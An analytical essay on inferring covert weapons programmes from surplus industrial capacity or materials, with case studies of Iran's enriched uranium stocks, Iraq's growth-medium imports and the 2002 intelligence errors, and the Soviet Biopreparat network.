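In four weeks, Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium shrank by 90.4 kg, enough to run the Tehran reactor for five to ten years. To make reactor fuel, Iran would have had to convert the hexafluoride into another chemical form, and the IAEA was not aware of any such conversion in that period. Meanwhile, the 60% stock grew by 32.3 kg. Iran had probably put the 20% material back into centrifuges to enrich it further, using up its supposed reserve of research fuel to make uranium the reactor could not burn.

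The 60% stock would be tiny as reactor fuel but is large as bomb material. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reported that by the IAEA's yardstick it was enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. Making a bomb's worth of 90% uranium from 60% feed, with 20% tails, takes only about 62 SWU, compared with 5,400 from natural uranium. Converting the entire stock would take about 560 SWU, or nine days at a plant with a capacity of 24,000 SWU a year, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the machines. This is consistent with the American estimate in the BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency* that Iran could have produced weapons-grade material in under two weeks, though building a bomb could have taken months.

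Enrichment level is therefore stronger evidence here than quantity. If Iran had owned ten times as much 5% uranium, about 60 tonnes, the stock would have looked more like the reactor fuel it was supposed to be, enough to run Bushehr for three years. No amount of 60% uranium would make sense as fuel for either Bushehr or the Tehran reactor. Laboratories can irradiate highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes, but according to the IAEA, the Iranian facility that separates them was not processing any uranium in June 2026. Because this was a year after the first strikes, it doesn't establish what Iran had planned earlier.

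Bargaining is a better alternative explanation. Iran abandoned the JCPOA's limits in steps from May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and each step gave it something to trade. Enrichment still had bargaining value in October 2026, when US Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in capacity to end the war. But uranium enriched to 60% is useful in negotiations largely because it is close to weapons grade. A government that stockpiles it for leverage also gains the option to build a weapon, whether or not it wanted one at the start.

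### Whether Iran had decided to build a weapon

Neither the IAEA nor American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had an active nuclear weapons programme. In May 2025 the IAEA reported on nuclear work at several sites that Iran had never declared. Three of the sites had been part of a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but the agency found "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same earlier that year.

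Some analysts thought this too generous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that weapons work continued after 2003 on a smaller scale and was better hidden, so a search for a "structured" programme could miss it. By contrast, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna treats the absence of evidence that material had gone to military use as confirmation that the programme was peaceful.

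Iran's argument goes too far, because finding no sign of a weapons programme lowers the probability that one exists by less when inspectors have limited access. Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the agency's questions about undeclared material. That statement is much weaker than a finding that Iran was building a bomb.

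Hibbs raised a more general objection to using declared plants as evidence. He observed that over seventy years, states seeking nuclear weapons had mostly used secret, dedicated programmes rather than diverting material and plant they had declared to inspectors. This matters because the argument from surplus capacity assumes that a prohibited programme usually produces a surplus. In the earlier example of 100 states, eight of the ten weapons programmes had a visible surplus. If only four did, because the others kept their plants hidden, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2, and finding a surplus would raise the probability of a weapons programme from 10% to 18% instead of 31%. Iran's own undeclared work before 2003 fits Hibbs's pattern.

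Hibbs was writing in 2014, however, before Iran had a stock of 60% uranium. A state with such a stock can combine the two routes, doing most of the enrichment in declared plants and the last part in secret. In June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 groups called cascades, each with about 160 machines. At 4 SWU a machine per year, the rate King's College London assumed for Iran's advanced models, one cascade could do 640 SWU a year. Once running, it could turn 60% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about five weeks. A secret plant that started from natural uranium would need more than 1,300 such machines to make one bomb's worth in a year. The declared plants therefore still mattered, because a secret plant that used their product could be much smaller.

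Even in 2025 Iran probably lacked the capacity to fuel Bushehr. If all 20,000 of its centrifuges had been advanced models producing 4 SWU each, they would have provided only about 80,000 SWU a year. The newest machines may exceed that rate, but many of the others were first-generation models.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the 12-day campaign, they had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported an estimate that the attacks had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action. Iran's known enrichment capacity had so fallen to almost nothing, but it was less certain what had happened to its uranium.

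The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September to resume inspections lasted until November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei and starting a longer war. By June 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or how many centrifuges remained. The often-quoted figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for the day the first bombs fell.

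Most of the evidence about what Iran did next is ambiguous. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), found no effort to rebuild enrichment, and said in its March testimony that American agencies were watching for early signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapons programme. The IAEA had seen regular traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Crissy (2026), in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, relayed a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines around its stockpile. This would make the uranium harder for anyone else to seize, but would also slow Iran's own access. One would expect this of a government that wanted to keep the material for later, as a bargaining chip or for a bomb, not of one in a hurry to use it.

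Inspectors have never seen the Iranian enrichment plant that worries them most. On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places the plant inside the Isfahan tunnel complex. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told member states on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the site or see the design.

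A plant like this falls between the two kinds that Hibbs distinguished. Iran has declared it, but nobody outside the country can measure its capacity, so it cannot be compared with reactor fuel needs. The plant may be an empty hall or rubble, or it may contain a working cascade. With the 60% stock also unaccounted for, even one cascade would be a proliferation concern.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also relevant to judging its intent. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November Iran added that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again.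 A state hiding a weapons programme would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared their findings would help its enemies choose targets. That fear does not explain why Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, four years before the bombing.

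## Iraq's growth media and the false alarms of 2002

In 1995 United Nations inspectors worked out that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and within months Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was making weapons again, partly because its chlorine plants and its orders for aluminium tubes seemed to exceed its lawful needs. Searchers found no such programmes after the 2003 invasion. The same kind of argument was right in 1995 and wrong in 2002, largely because of what people had chosen to count.

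### A weapons plant presented as a feed factory

Al Hakam was Iraq's main factory for biological agents, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected the country in 2002 and 2003. Iraq built the factory in the desert about 60 km from Baghdad between March and December 1988. No foreign contractor worked on the site, and Iraq ordered the equipment in the names of other organisations. The factory began making botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison, early in 1989 and anthrax in 1990. By the Gulf War of January 1991 it had made thousands of litres of agent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' site profile, *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*.

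Because the American-led coalition did not know what Al Hakam was, it did not bomb the plant. It did bomb a baby-milk factory at Abu Ghraib, which it had mistaken for an important biological weapons site.

After the war the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons. Iraq denied having any, scrubbed Al Hakam and presented it as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from yeast or other microbes. In 1992 Iraq added a biopesticide made from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills caterpillars and is related to the one that causes anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, part of the final report of the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, quotes a senior weapons scientist who called both projects a "100% cover story".

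The fermenters were civilian machines, so their presence could not show whether Iraq intended to make weapons. One production line had come from a livestock vaccine factory, and another vessel had come from a pilot plant for single-cell protein. Al Hakam's former chief anthrax technician told the Iraq Survey Group that his colleagues could have switched the biopesticide line to anthrax in about a week.

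Inspectors who first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 were suspicious because of the air defences, the bunkers, the hurried construction and the weak economic case for making protein there. But their samples tested negative, and the production buildings had so little protection against leaks that the inspectors, judging by the standards they knew, thought the plant unsuitable for dangerous organisms. Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers. UNSCOM (1995), the UN Special Commission then responsible for disarming Iraq, later noted that the animal house, in another building, by contrast had expensive air filters that a feed factory would not need.

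Al Hakam was also too small for its cover story. Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who ran it, put Iraq's need for single-cell protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a longer account of the programme. In 1993 the plant produced about 10 tonnes, nearly all of it yeast recovered from brewery waste. A much larger fermenter that Iraq planned to install would have made about 500 tonnes a year, roughly a four-hundredth of the need. An Iraqi study described by the Survey Group put the need at only 70 tonnes, but it also found that the plant could make only kilograms. On both estimates, Al Hakam's capacity fell short of the civilian need. Iran's enrichment plants were likewise too small to meet the needs of the reactor at Bushehr.

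Iraq saw the weakness in its story and tried to fix it by expanding Al Hakam. Between 1992 and 1994 it installed home-built fermenters of 5 cubic metres and put up buildings for one of 50 cubic metres. The expansion narrowed the gap between capacity and declared civilian need, but each new fermenter also increased the amount of anthrax the plant could make. An analyst who tracked only the gap might have found the change reassuring.

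UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have meant the expanded plant to actually make civilian goods whenever it had no urgent need for weapons, though the business case was poor. Commercial producers, including those in Europe, had mostly abandoned making protein from petroleum products, the process Iraq chose for its large plant.

The biopesticide was more suspicious than the protein, because it barely worked. In Iraq's own tests in July 1995, samples killed 13% to 23% of insect larvae. UNSCOM's laboratories found that the bacteria in almost every sample lacked the gene for the insect-killing protein, and that most of the dried powder had particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, small enough to inhale. Farmers complained that the powder blew away in a cloud. UNMOVIC was more cautious about these results. The bacteria could have lost the gene during production, since one colony still had it, and the fine particles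 probably came from the clay Iraq mixed with the spores. The product could have come from a weapons team practising with a harmless bacterium or from an incompetent pesticide factory.

### The inspectors' material balance

Bacteria feed on a nutrient mixture called a growth medium. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, in autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological purchases and tried to draw up a material balance, which checks whether the amount imported equals the total of what has been used, what is still in store and any documented losses.

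The inspectors first examined Iraq's imports of growth medium. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, had bought nearly 39,000 kg of it. Iraq told the inspectors that the office had been buying for the Ministry of Health. This was possible in principle, because hospital laboratories use growth medium to grow bacteria from patients' samples and diagnose infections.

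They then compared the purchase with what hospitals used. Iraq declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg of such media a year between 1987 and 1994. The 1988 shipments would have lasted them at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg.

The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Growth medium spoils quickly once someone opens the container, so suppliers normally send it to diagnostic laboratories in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg, and one of the largest held at least half a year's supply for all the country's hospitals. The purchasing office had bought only a few types of medium. These did not include the ones hospitals used most, but they were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

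Finally, the inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Even if hospitals had taken all their medium from this purchase since 1988, they would have used no more than about 1.4 tonnes by early 1995.

Iraq called the quantity and packaging of the growth medium a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to regional hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, in the unrest after the Gulf War. None had gone to hospitals in places without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not tried to resupply the hospitals that had supposedly lost their stock, though it still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. It produced documents to show that the medium had reached the health service, but later had to admit that officials had "recreated" them.

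Other purchases undermined the claim that the order was a mistake. UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq bought more growth medium in 1989 and 1990, some of it again in large packages. The Ministry of Health also kept buying small amounts through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same ones. A clerk might have added too many zeros to an order, but that would not explain why the ministry kept ordering the same media after such a large purchase.

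UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its assessment in February 1995. In April it told the Security Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these materials and used part of them to make biological agents. In an October 1996 report, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, it said it had reached an "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. Iraq had confessed by then, so the earlier wording better reflects what the evidence could support without a confession. The evidence also included more than the growth medium. Iraq had bought machines for filling containers and a dryer that could make particles of a size suited to biological weapons, and it had falsified the paperwork for one of Al Hakam's fermenters.

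On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had used the growth medium to make anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied having put them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then named two more production sites and disclosed that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. In mid-1996 UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam and the remaining medium.

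### Why a consumable input was the better test

Growth medium was better evidence than fermenters because production uses it up. A fermenter looks much the same whether it has made anthrax, made animal feed or stood idle, and workers can remove the traces with disinfectant. Iraq disinfected its fermenters well enough that samples from 1991 came back negative. But disinfectant could not account for the 17 tonnes of missing growth medium, so Iraq had to either produce the medium or explain believably where it had gone.

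Growth medium is also easier to measure than production capacity. Inspectors can weigh a drum of medium, but what a plant could produce depends on how many hours it runs, how well the staff know their work and whether spare parts arrive. Foreign companies had sold Iraq the medium, so much of the evidence was outside Iraq, where the government could not alter it.

The growth media also had a narrow civilian use. Fermenters can make vaccines, yoghurt cultures, yeast, feed and pesticide, and a government can always say it plans to make more of them. Media of the types and in the quantities that Iraq had bought had one declared customer, whose yearly consumption was on record. The argument's first premise, that outsiders can estimate civilian need, was therefore unusually secure, as was its third, that innocent causes seldom produce such a surplus. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of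 weapons programmes but only 1% of peaceful ones would leave a discrepancy like this. The likelihood ratio would be 80, and a 10% prior probability of a weapons programme would rise to about 90%.

A national balance can also reveal production at a site that nobody suspects. In late 1990 Iraq took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and, by its own account, made 5,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin there in about three months. The plant was a real vaccine factory built by a foreign company, and it had no surplus capacity. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 judged it legitimate because nobody had altered its design. The growth medium used to make the toxin would still have been missing from the national accounts, though the accounts could not have shown where it went. The disguise was much smaller than the Soviet one, which placed weapons capacity inside a real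 civilian industry.

The test has gaps. Tracking bacterial medium was of little use for detecting aflatoxin, a mould poison that Iraq made by hand in glass flasks at an agricultural research centre. A state can also stop importing medium and make its own. During the 1990s Iraqi scientists learned to make it from food-processing and farm waste. One of them found that *Bacillus thuringiensis* formed spores almost perfectly in this medium, and the Iraq Survey Group thought it would probably suit anthrax too. Taha admitted that such medium would make monitoring difficult. The Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used it for anthrax after 1991, but inspectors could no longer have relied on foreign sales records.

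### Chlorine and phenol

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers, which stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The CIA published some of the reasoning in a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*.

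One argument in the CIA's white paper concerned chlorine and phenol plants near Fallujah. Iraq needed chlorine to purify drinking water, and phenol goes into resins and disinfectants, but both can also be used to make the ingredients of chemical weapons. The white paper argued that Iraq's three other chlorine plants, together with imports, were "more than sufficient to meet Iraq's civilian needs for water treatment". It added that Iraq had imported 15 million kg of chlorine under a UN programme since 1997 and used only 10 million. The CIA inferred from this that Iraq might be diverting some of its domestically produced chlorine to weapons.

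The chlorine argument resembles the one about growth medium, but the surplus was far smaller. Iraq had used about 2 million kg of imported chlorine a year, so the 5 million kg left over was two and a half years' supply, compared with 195 years' supply of medium. A country under sanctions, with unreliable deliveries and failing waterworks, could easily end up with that much in store. The estimate of need also left out industrial uses of chlorine, in bleach, paper and plastics. The passage gave no comparable figures for phenol.

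The CIA also misinterpreted the leftover chlorine. The growth medium was suspicious because 17 tonnes were unaccounted for, whereas the white paper itself listed the 5 million kg of chlorine as still in stock. If Iraq had been diverting its own chlorine to weapons and leaving the waterworks short, it would probably have used more of the imports. To show diversion, the agencies needed to know how much chlorine the Iraqi plants had produced and where it had gone, but the white paper relied on the plants' capacity instead.

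The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. Any spare chlorine capacity therefore had some other cause. Iraq may well have had more chlorine than it needed to treat water, so the second premise may have been true, but the third failed because innocent causes could easily produce a surplus of that size.

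### The aluminium tubes

The dispute over the tubes was more about their specifications than their number. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and most of the American agencies believed they were for uranium centrifuge rotors. Iraq maintained that they were for artillery rockets. CIA analysts replied that the tubes were more expensive and had stricter specifications than rockets required. The estimate called the attempt to buy them, along with orders for magnets and machine tools, "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme.

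Two parts of the government dissented in the estimate. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had the most experience with centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably not for enrichment, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were far more likely to be for rockets, partly because of the very large number of tubes and the lack of secrecy about buying them.

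The bureau's point about numbers reverses the usual argument from excess quantity, because the number of tubes fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Iraq had no working enrichment plant, and a country still trying to get its first centrifuges to run has little use for tens of thousands of rotors. A rocket factory uses tubes in bulk because an army has to replace the rockets it fires.

After the invasion, the Survey Group concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets was the best explanation for the tubes, and it found no evidence of a concerted attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. The first premise failed here because the analysts misjudged what the permitted use required. They assumed engineers would order only what a rocket strictly needed, but engineers who copy an existing design or want better accuracy may ask for closer tolerances than an outsider thinks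 sensible. Comparing the tubes with *civilian* need would have been even more misleading, since their lawful use was in a conventional weapon.

### The missing anthrax

The growth medium came up again in the US case for war. In December 2002 the State Department said Iraq had failed to account for at least 2,160 kg of it. The following month the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, told reporters that Iraq had probably made two to four times as much anthrax and other biological agents as it had declared, and that nobody knew where they were.

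The suspicion about past production was at least partly right. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of the medium Iraq had declared "lost" had been used to make undeclared anthrax between 1989 and early 1991. But a material balance cannot show when a weapons programme was active or whether its products still exist. The missing medium was good evidence that Iraq had once made more anthrax than it admitted, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had the anthrax twelve years later, because Iraq could have disposed of it.

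Iraq seems to have destroyed anthrax from Al Hakam in 1991. According to the Washington Times (2005), Taha told her interrogators after the invasion that in April 1991 her staff had moved the anthrax to a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Later that year, she said, they treated it with chemicals and dumped it near the palace, beside a barracks of the Special Republican Guard. Fox News (2005) reported that her silence about this in 2003 encouraged people who believed that Iraq still had biological weapons. She may have kept silent to hide from Saddam where the anthrax had been dumped, rather than to conceal a stockpile.

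The Survey Group found that Iraq had kept some dual-use capacity. It judged that Iraq could have restarted a basic biological programme within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to, but found no indication that Iraq was pursuing this. The agencies had mistaken the capacity for a programme. The Survey Group also did not find the mobile germ factories that American officials had described before the war. Two captured trailers turned out to be for making hydrogen, and the Survey Group had severe doubts about the source of the original story.

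A high prior was reasonable in 2002, because Iraq had run a large secret programme and lied about it for four years, until bookkeeping exposed the lie in 1995. But a high prior makes almost any surplus look like confirmation, even when the evidence is weak, and can lead people to discount contrary evidence. In March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported that radar searches had found no underground plants or stores for chemical or biological weapons, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. The Congressional Research Service (2003) recorded that the chief inspectors, in each of their reports that year, found Iraq's cooperation on process good but substantive evidence of disarmament lacking.

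By 2003, even a completely honest Iraqi government could not have fully accounted for its weapons, because Iraq had destroyed them in 1991 without UN supervision and got rid of many of the records at the same time. When inspectors later tested the dump sites, they found traces of anthrax but could not work out how much Iraq had dumped there.

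## Soviet weapons capacity inside a real civilian industry

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme, much of it inside an industry that made antibiotics, vaccines and feed supplements. Al Hakam, Iraq's supposed feed factory, did not match its cover story well, but many of the Soviet plants did make civilian goods. The Soviet case is therefore a hard test of the fourth premise, that a prohibited programme usually produces a surplus, because the surplus capacity existed but outsiders could not see it.

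### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that it formally belonged to the civilian agency that ran the microbiological industry, but that the defence ministry funded it and a lieutenant general headed it. It had about 40 research and production facilities. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, identifies four institutes in Russia and a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan as the core of the weapons work.

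Biopreparat controlled the world's second-largest antibiotics industry and exported medicines and veterinary products to many developing countries. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* credits it with laying the foundation for Russia's largest pharmaceutical producer. Some of its enterprises apparently did no weapons work. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, mentions two in Vilnius that allegedly served only as cover.

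Experts disagree about how much of the work was civilian. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, wrote that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the total at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites, which is hard to reconcile with such a large antibiotics business. CISSM gives the same 15% for civilian work done as cover at the secret institutes, where the figure is more believable. Leitenberg found no information on what proportion of the facilities or staff did prohibited work.

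Even people inside the institutes heard different accounts of their work. Every secret activity had a cover story, or "legend", according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). Outsiders would hear that an institute did civilian research, and anyone who learned of work on dangerous microbes would hear that it was for defence against biological attack. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, CISSM counted only 30 of 4,200 staff with the clearance to know that the work was offensive, though others may well have guessed.

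### Mobilisation capacity at Stepnogorsk

*Mobilisation capacity* is industrial plant that a state keeps ready to switch to weapons production in a crisis. Biopreparat had a department for this, which kept mothballed equipment in workshops, usually inside working biochemical factories. A plan reportedly specified which agents the workshops would make if ordered, and how much of each. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts at least seven or eight mobilisation plants. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order.

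Idle machinery was common in Soviet industry, so an empty workshop was weak evidence of a biological weapons programme. A Russian analyst quoted by Leitenberg said that almost all the military production lines in defence factories belonged to a reserve that managers could not legally sell or convert. Alibek and Handelman (1999) estimate in *Biohazard* that the commission coordinating military production effectively controlled two thirds of the country's industrial enterprises. One factory in Stepnogorsk made ball bearings for both tractors and tanks.

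Stepnogorsk had a civilian biotechnology plant before it had a weapons plant. In 1970 the government ordered the microbiological industry to grow faster, and construction began there on a factory called Progress. It became the largest plant in the industry, with 2,000 workers, and made herbicides, feed supplements and ethanol in huge steel tanks. In 1982 construction began on the weapons plant, the Scientific Experimental and Production Base, on the land behind Progress. The base took over anthrax work from a military site at Sverdlovsk, where an accidental release in 1979 had killed about 70 people.

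Progress supplied the base with electricity, heat, specialists and a civilian cover. The base also developed some civilian products, including a tuberculosis vaccine and ginseng biomass. But its main building held ten fermenters of 20 cubic metres each, and the base had bunkers with concrete walls two metres thick for filling bomblets and storing agent.

The most widely repeated estimate is that the base, once mobilised, could have made 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. Bozheyeva and colleagues attribute this to "Western experts", but their note cites only a May 1998 interview with a US defence official. NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”* repeats the figure but lists their paper as a source, so it isn't independent confirmation. Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan’s Stepnogorsk* instead gives the capacity as 300 tons a year.

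Other figures for the plant do not match this estimate. Bozheyeva and colleagues also cite a US defence official's figure of 1.5 tonnes of concentrated bacterial slurry per three-day production cycle. About 100 such cycles fit into ten months and would produce 150 tonnes, half the usual estimate.

Ken Alibek, who had run the base, implied a much higher figure. In his memoir he calculated that one 20-ton fermenter could make enough anthrax for a missile, at least 400 kg in dry form, in one or two days. Ten fermenters working at that rate for 300 days would make between 600 and 1,200 tonnes. But Alibek was describing a short burst at full capacity, which the plant probably could not have sustained for ten months. The weights of slurry and dry powder are also not directly comparable. Still, by any of these estimates, the base could have made hundreds of tonnes.

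Nobody tested the estimates, because full production never took place. In 1989 the authorities decided to mothball some of the lines and convert the rest to civilian products such as insulin, but the Soviet Union broke up before they could carry out the plan.

### Why output statistics would have shown nothing odd

Soviet output figures for antibiotics and feed supplements could have been accurate and still not shown what Stepnogorsk could make in a war, because idle production lines add nothing to output statistics. The growth-medium check that later exposed Iraq would not have worked well either. The base could prepare about 30,000 tonnes of nutrient medium a year in its own building, so it may not have needed foreign sales that could be traced, and mothballed fermenters use no medium.

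Even an analyst who knew the capacity of every Soviet plant would have needed an estimate of civilian need to compare it with. In a market economy, sales are a reasonable starting point, because a company with ten times as many fermenters as its orders require will probably lose money. Soviet planners instead set production targets and had plants built to meet them. Progress was built because of a decree to expand the industry, whether or not customers wanted that much ethanol, so a large plant with weak demand for its products would not have seemed unusual.

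Medical need was no better as a measure. Leitenberg describes the Soviet Union, and then Russia, as "in dire need of every pharmaceutical product imaginable", with vaccine production standards neglected for decades. A government accused of having too many fermenters could have truthfully replied that its hospitals were short of the drugs that fermenters help to make, even if it also had a surplus of fermenters.

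The base faced market competition only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 the government of Kazakhstan turned it into a company making medical and other civilian goods. The large buildings were expensive to heat and maintain, and the company's products cost too much to compete. One would expect this of a plant built for war, but many ordinary Soviet factories also struggled once they had to cover their own costs, so the failure alone would not have been strong evidence of a military purpose.

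### What Western governments knew before 1989

In a 1963 estimate quoted by Leitenberg, American intelligence agencies reported no known Soviet plant for mass-producing biological agents and no evidence of stockpiles, but warned that research laboratories and existing vaccine plants "could provide these agents in quantity". This judgement about capability would have been true of any country with a sizeable vaccine industry. The agencies did not claim that the Soviet Union had more vaccine plants than it needed.

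According to Davis, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. Some monitoring continued, and DIA's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a declassified American intelligence report, describes decades of US monitoring of the offensive programme. Officials also leaked the names of suspected sites to the press, and six of these later turned out to belong to the nominally civilian network. The agencies were therefore right about some of the plants, but there is little public evidence that they identified them by comparing plant size with civilian need.

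A building's layout can reveal more about its purpose than its size does. A vaccine factory may need a large fermentation hall, but it has little use for storage bunkers like those at Stepnogorsk, which could reportedly survive a nuclear attack. Even these were hard to recognise, because from the outside they looked like small grassy hills.

The strongest public sign of a violation before 1989 was the anthrax epidemic at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Beecher reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (March 1980) that American officials rejected this explanation and suspected an accident at a germ warfare plant. The deaths that alerted them would have been just as suspicious near a small plant as near a large one.

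Outsiders had not found most of the facilities. A classified 1992 American report listed 16 known and suspected sites, up from nine identified earlier, and the number soon rose to 20. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 across all the ministries involved. An analyst who knew of fewer than half the sites could not have measured the country's total capacity, let alone how much of it exceeded civilian need.

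### The defectors and the visits

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described a network of nominally civilian laboratories working on weapons. According to The Guardian (2001), Western officials were cautious about his account at first because they knew little about him. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed it. He had by then risen from head of the Stepnogorsk base to Biopreparat's second-in-command, and could describe the whole organisation.

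The defectors' evidence had limits. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, points out that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. CISSM disputes Alibek's claim about plans to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological agents, which he had not mentioned in his debriefings. But there is also other evidence that the programme existed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and researchers later obtained Communist Party documents that discussed it.

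A joint British and American team secretly made the first visit to Biopreparat facilities in January 1991. Pasechnik had defected more than a year earlier, which gave the Soviet authorities time to prepare. They had removed special equipment from the mothballed workshops, destroying some of it and storing the rest elsewhere. They sent Stepnogorsk's weapons-filling machines to Russia in 1990 and 1991. According to CISSM, Soviet officials lied to the visitors about what they were seeing. The visitors already had Pasechnik's account, so the size of the buildings could at most confirm a programme they knew about.

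Scale mattered more in later visits. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials inspected four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. A newspaper report quoted by Leitenberg said they found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" that still had links to the Russian military. This is very close to the argument from surplus capacity. That argument was more convincing than it would have been in 1980, because defectors had explained what the infrastructure was for and Russia was moving towards a market economy, in which idle facilities needed a commercial explanation.

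Russian officials made a similar accusation against the United States. After Russian inspectors visited the drug company Pfizer in 1994, Radio Moscow alleged that it was producing biological weapons. By 1995 diplomats were claiming that commercial drug plants gave the American government a standby capacity to make them. Leitenberg treats the charge against Pfizer as disinformation. But counting fermenters could not have disproved the claim about standby capacity, because a large drug industry has plenty of equipment that could make biological agents. A large civilian industry can therefore hide a weapons programme or make a country without one look suspicious.

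### How a large sector hides a surplus

The capacity a weapons programme needs depends mainly on military plans and hardly at all on the size of the civilian industry. Suppose a programme needs 200 cubic metres of fermenters, as much as Stepnogorsk's main building had, and outsiders can estimate civilian need to within 20%. If the civilian industry needs 500 cubic metres, the estimate could be off by 100, so an extra 200 would stand out. If the industry needs 10,000, the estimate could be off by 2,000, enough to hide ten plants like Stepnogorsk.

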